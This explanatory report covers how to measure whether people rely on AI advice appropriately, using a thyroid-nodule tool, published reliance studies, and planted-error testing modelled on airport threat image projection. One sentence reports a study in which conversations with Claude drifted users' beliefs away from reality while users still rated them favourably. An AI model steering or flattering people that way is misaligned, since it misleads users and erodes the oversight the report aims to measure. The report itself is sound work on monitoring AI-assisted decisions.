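Suppose a hospital tries two designs on 1,000 thyroid nodules. The tool alone is right on 800 of them, and doctors alone on 700.

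| | Design X | Design Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 792 of 800 (99%) | 680 of 800 (85%) |
| Wrong advice corrected | 8 of 200 (4%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| **Final accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** |
| Compared with doctors alone | +10 points | +10 points |
| Compared with the tool alone | 0 | 0 |
| Cases in which the doctor followed the tool | 98% | 76% |
| **Discrimination** | **3 points** | **45 points** |

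Doctors using design X approve nearly all of the tool's answers, while those using design Y catch most of its errors but introduce as many as they correct.

Design Y is more promising because its doctors could become more accurate just by overriding the tool less readily. In the standard model of signal detection, people override when their doubt passes a threshold. If design Y's doctors kept only the 100 or so overrides they were surest of, about two thirds would be right, and accuracy would rise to about 83%. The same change would barely improve accuracy with design X. Even without this change, design Y is better if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice.

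These rates do not show whether the operator relied on the tool or reached the same answer independently, a problem Ibrahim and colleagues point out in measures of agreement. If operators answer before seeing the advice, the tester can limit the analysis to cases where the first answer and the advice differed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts these cases by whether the person was right at first and whether they switched, which gives two more rates: how often people who were wrong switched to right advice, and how often people who were right kept their answer against wrong advice.

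But answering first also changes how people use advice. The veterinary radiologists who answered first held on to their own findings. If a tool will show its advice at once, the hospital should test it that way and measure what people can do alone in a separate group without the tool.

### Why agreement, trust and satisfaction mislead

A vendor could advertise design X by saying that doctors agree with the tool 98% of the time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure distinguishes following good advice from following bad advice. Sixteen reported final accuracy, which would not distinguish design X from design Y.

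Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence describe how people see a system but do not show whether they rely on it appropriately. People may trust a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

Studies define "appropriate reliance" differently. Suppose a doctor's first answer is right, the tool agrees, and the doctor keeps the answer. Ten of the 22 studies used a definition that counts this as appropriate reliance. Another ten used one that excludes it, because nobody can tell whether the tool made a difference. A buyer comparing two products on this measure should ask for the four counts behind it.

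People can be more satisfied with a tool that leads them to worse decisions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose cars using either ordinary search or a language model. Participants found the language model more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs or actions drifted from reality, but they still rated the conversations favourably.

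Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring separately whether people suspect an error, whether they check, and whether the result changes what they do. This would help a designer choose a remedy, since a doctor who never opens the earlier scans needs different help from one who opens them and misses the growth. Software can record whether the doctor opened the scans, but not whether the doctor understood them.

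### Following at the wrong rate, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start from a contradiction. When a person using an AI does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who count the errors often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which they call relying on it too much.

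To resolve this, Guo and colleagues look at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. They define the reliance level as the share of these cases in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare four scores:

- the **baseline**, *R*₀, is the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better;
- the **benchmark**, *R*, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and all the evidence, and always follows the one more likely to be right;
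- the **constrained benchmark**, *R*ₘ, is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real people did;
- the **actual score**, *B*, is what those people achieved.

The most that collaboration could add is *R* − *R*₀, and Guo and colleagues express both kinds of loss as a share of it:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

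Suppose doctors and a tool agree on 800 of 1,000 nodules and are right on 720 of those. They disagree on the other 200. In 80 of these disagreements, the patient has earlier scans that the tool cannot read, and the doctor is right in 60. In the other 120, the tool is right in 100. An ideal decision-maker would follow the doctor's judgment in the 80 cases and the tool's in the 120. The doctors follow the tool in only 90 disagreements, including 24 with earlier scans. Within each group, they choose no better than chance.

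| | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 800 |
| Baseline (the tool alone) | 840 |
| Benchmark | 880 |
| Constrained benchmark, following the tool 90 times | 860 |
| Actual score | 832 |

The reliance loss is 20/40, or 50%, and the discrimination loss is 28/40, or 70%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because the doctors did worse than the tool alone. Telling these doctors to trust the tool more would address only the 20 decisions lost because they followed it too rarely. To recover the other 28, the hospital has to help the doctors notice which patients have earlier scans.

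Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, people answered law-school entrance questions with AI help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations made them rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

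In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also using the people's answers, so the experiment was unlikely to show people improving on the AI. A hospital can avoid running such a trial by first estimating *R* − *R*₀ from a small sample.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. For their main figures, Guo and colleagues assumed the ideal decision-maker could have known each case's recorded outcome, which sets the standard too high and makes the losses look larger. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which sets the standard too low, and reached the same conclusions.

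### A richer display that changed only how often people followed

An experiment with used-car prices shows why a designer needs both rates. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. The participants had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were dealers. Each person judged 16 listings with photographs, technical details and AI advice. Three car experts had decided the right answers, and the AI was right on 75% of the listings.

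Some people saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. A conflict between these two was meant to warn people to be careful. Half of each group also got written explanations.

| What people saw | Final accuracy | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points |
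| With separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points |
| With an explanation | 63.9% | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points |
| With both | 66.9% | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points |

People were five points more accurate with the richest display than with the plainest because they followed the AI's advice more often and it was usually right. They also followed wrong advice more often, and their ability to tell right advice from wrong hardly changed, so a vendor would be wrong to present the gain as better judgment. Every group still did worse than the AI alone.

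People overrode the AI in 30.5% of judgments. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all judgments and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to add an error as to remove one. Overriding the AI at random would have added three errors for each one removed, so people had some ability to spot its mistakes, but not enough to justify overriding it so often.

Showing the separate verdicts changed people's behaviour when the verdicts agreed, but made almost no difference when they conflicted. When the verdicts agreed, people followed right advice 80.0% of the time instead of 70.8%, but corrected only 25.0% of wrong advice instead of 37.5%. Agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model.

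In a real product, conflicting verdicts might well predict errors, and people who learned how cases turned out might start using them, but the participants in this experiment got no feedback. Each person also saw only about four pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement in how well people told good advice from bad.

### Planting errors in real work

A tool's serious errors may be too rare in normal use to test whether people catch them. If a tool makes one dangerous mistake in 1,000 cases, a hospital needs about 80,000 cases to collect 80 mistakes, and it will not discover them all. Evaluators can instead plant errors and record whether operators catch them. Anthropic did this by showing paid testers a dangerous command.

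Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately reveals that the item was fake, and the screener checks the bag again without it. Regulators supervise the practice, and the UK Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the image sets that airports may install.

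*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more projected images also did better in the covert tests, with nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item for each standard deviation increase in their score. However, they found real items less often than projected ones, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would stop 90% of real threats.

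Planted errors also show when attention fails. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes a study of airport checkpoints in which detection began to fall after ten minutes under a high workload, then fell faster as the shift went on.

For the thyroid tool, the hospital could put old nodules with known biopsy results into the doctors' normal queue, some with right advice and some with wrong advice. It should not show false advice about a current patient, because a doctor could act on it before the software reveals the test. The airport's system recorded only whether screeners caught the projected items, so a screener who raised the alarm on every bag would have scored 100%. Including old cases with right advice avoids this problem because it lets the hospital measure *A* as well as *C*.

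### How many planted cases are enough

Suppose doctors catch 80% of planted errors when the tool is new, and the hospital wants to know if this later falls to 60%. The usual formula for the number of planted errors in each period is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 79

Using 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The hospital therefore needs about 80 planted errors at the start and another 80 later. To detect a fall from 80% to 75%, it would need about 1,090 in each period.

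Ten doctors who each see one planted error a week will see 80 in eight weeks, but a single doctor would need about a year and a half. The formula also assumes that every case is independent. The hospital learns less from several cases seen by the same doctor than from the same number seen by different doctors, so it should aim for more than 80.

Planted errors are better for judging a team than for judging one person. At one airport, Buser and colleagues found that about 100 test images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone's job. By the last six months of the study, 82% of screeners had not seen enough images to reach that level. Scores had risen, perhaps because screeners had become familiar with the images,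 and the average was so high that the test no longer separated good screeners from weaker ones.

### Surveillance and gaming

Under EU rules, screeners who score too low must retrain, and some airports also reward or penalise them for their scores. A doctor who expects the same treatment has a reason to look for signs that a case is a test instead of signs of disease. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags, so choosing images carefully can solve much of the problem.

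The hospital should tell its staff that it plants errors, reserve individual scores for coaching, and replace old cases before doctors start to recognise them. Planting errors every week may make doctors more alert than they would be without the test, because people find common targets more often than rare ones. This is good for patients, but it means that the measured rate applies only while the testing continues.

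### Review times, overrides and old cases

The hospital can learn from data it already has if it does not read too much into any one figure. Review time is the easiest to misread, because a longer average is not clearly better. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer resisted more wrong advice but also rejected more right advice. It is more useful to check whether doctors spend longer on hard nodules than on easy ones, judging difficulty by how much independent readers disagreed. If doctors take eight seconds over both, they are probably approving by routine.

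A falling override rate could mean that the tool has improved or that doctors have stopped checking it, so the hospital should also track the share of overrides that turn out to be right. After a software update, it should compare the tool's accuracy and the override rate with their earlier levels. If the tool becomes less accurate and doctors override it no more often than before, they are not noticing its errors.

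Audits of past cases can find errors that nobody noticed at the time, but only if the hospital chooses the cases at random. When doctor and tool both call a nodule harmless, nobody does a biopsy, so an auditor who looks only at biopsied nodules would miss any mistake they shared. The hospital should have an expert who has not seen the tool's advice reassess a random sample of the nodules that nobody biopsied, and should follow those patients long enough to learn the outcome. This takes expert time, and the answer may arrive years after the design has changed.

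None of these rates works for the frail cancer patient's choice, because it has no right answer. The hospital can instead ask patients afterwards whether the doctor understood what they wanted.

### Testing for months

Most experiments last one session. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Such studies can rule out a design that fails immediately, but they cannot show how a doctor will use the tool after six months.

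Wang and Baiocchi, who defined the skilling effect, propose measuring it with three others. They would randomly assign operators to always have the tool, never have it, start using it at different times, or lose it at different times. In month six, invented results might look like this:

| Doctors in month six | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 70% |
| Using it for the first time | 78% |
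| Used it from the start | 72% |
| Used it until now, then lost it | 66% |

The immediate effect is the gain for first-time users, 78 − 70 = +8 points, and is the only one of these effects that a one-session study would have found. The habituation effect is the change in that gain with repeated use, 72 − 78 = −6. These two add up to the global effect of +2, the hospital's gain from the tool in month six. The skilling effect is 66 − 70 = −4.

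If the tool does harm at first but helps later, the hospital should give doctors realistic practice before they use it on patients. If an early benefit shrinks, the hospital needs to find out why. Doctors may have begun to accept all of the tool's advice, which lowers *C*, or to ignore it, which lowers *A*.

This design needs many operators. With twelve monthly steps, it takes at least 24 doctors just to put one in each group, and far more to get a useful estimate. The tool must also stay the same throughout, which few vendors will promise. A hospital with fewer doctors could randomly give half of them the tool and compare the two groups each month. This comparison measures the global effect more efficiently but cannot separate its parts.

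Many trials instead decide at random, case by case, whether the doctor sees the advice. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the estimate when experience with the tool changes behaviour, because a doctor who gets advice on half the cases does not develop the same habits as one who gets it on all. The hospital's plan to set its thyroid trigger by randomly varying the timing of advice between cases has the same weakness. This is reasonable for choosing a first threshold, but the hospital should later check the result by comparing groups of doctors who each use one timing throughout.

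### Signs that call for a redesign

| Sign | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The pair stays less accurate than the tool, and most overrides are wrong | Operators add little on these cases | Let them follow the tool, and ask for judgment only where they have extra evidence |
| Operators follow right and wrong advice almost equally often | The display persuades without helping them check | Remove explanations nobody can verify, and show evidence the tool did not use |
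| Correction of planted errors falls from 80% to 60% | Fatigue or habit | Prompt less often, shorten sessions or add a second reader |
| Hard cases get no more time than easy ones | Routine approval | Have operators answer first on the hard cases |
| Overrides do not increase when the tool gets worse | Operators do not know its recent record | Tell them how cases turned out |
| First answers become less accurate over the years | Loss of skill | Increase practice without advice |

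The hospital should set its limits for acceptable test results before the tool goes live, because the people who chose the tool will be tempted to explain away a bad result afterwards. If doctors still miss most planted errors after a redesign, the hospital should stop counting their review as a safeguard. It should then use the tool on those cases only if the tool's record and the remaining safeguards are good enough without that review.
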